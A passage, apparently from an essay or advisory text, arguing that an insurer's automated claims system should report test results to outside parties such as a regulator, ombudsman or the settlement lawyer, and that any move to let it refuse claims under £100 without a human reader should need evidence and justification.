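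Those results should go to someone outside the insurer, such as a regulator, an ombudsman or the lawyer who negotiated the settlement, because the claimant won't be there to notice when the skeleton changes. The undertaking should also say how the insurer can ask to change it. If the insurer later wants the skeleton to refuse claims under £100 without a human reader, it would have to provide test results for those refusals and explain why the people affected should accept them.
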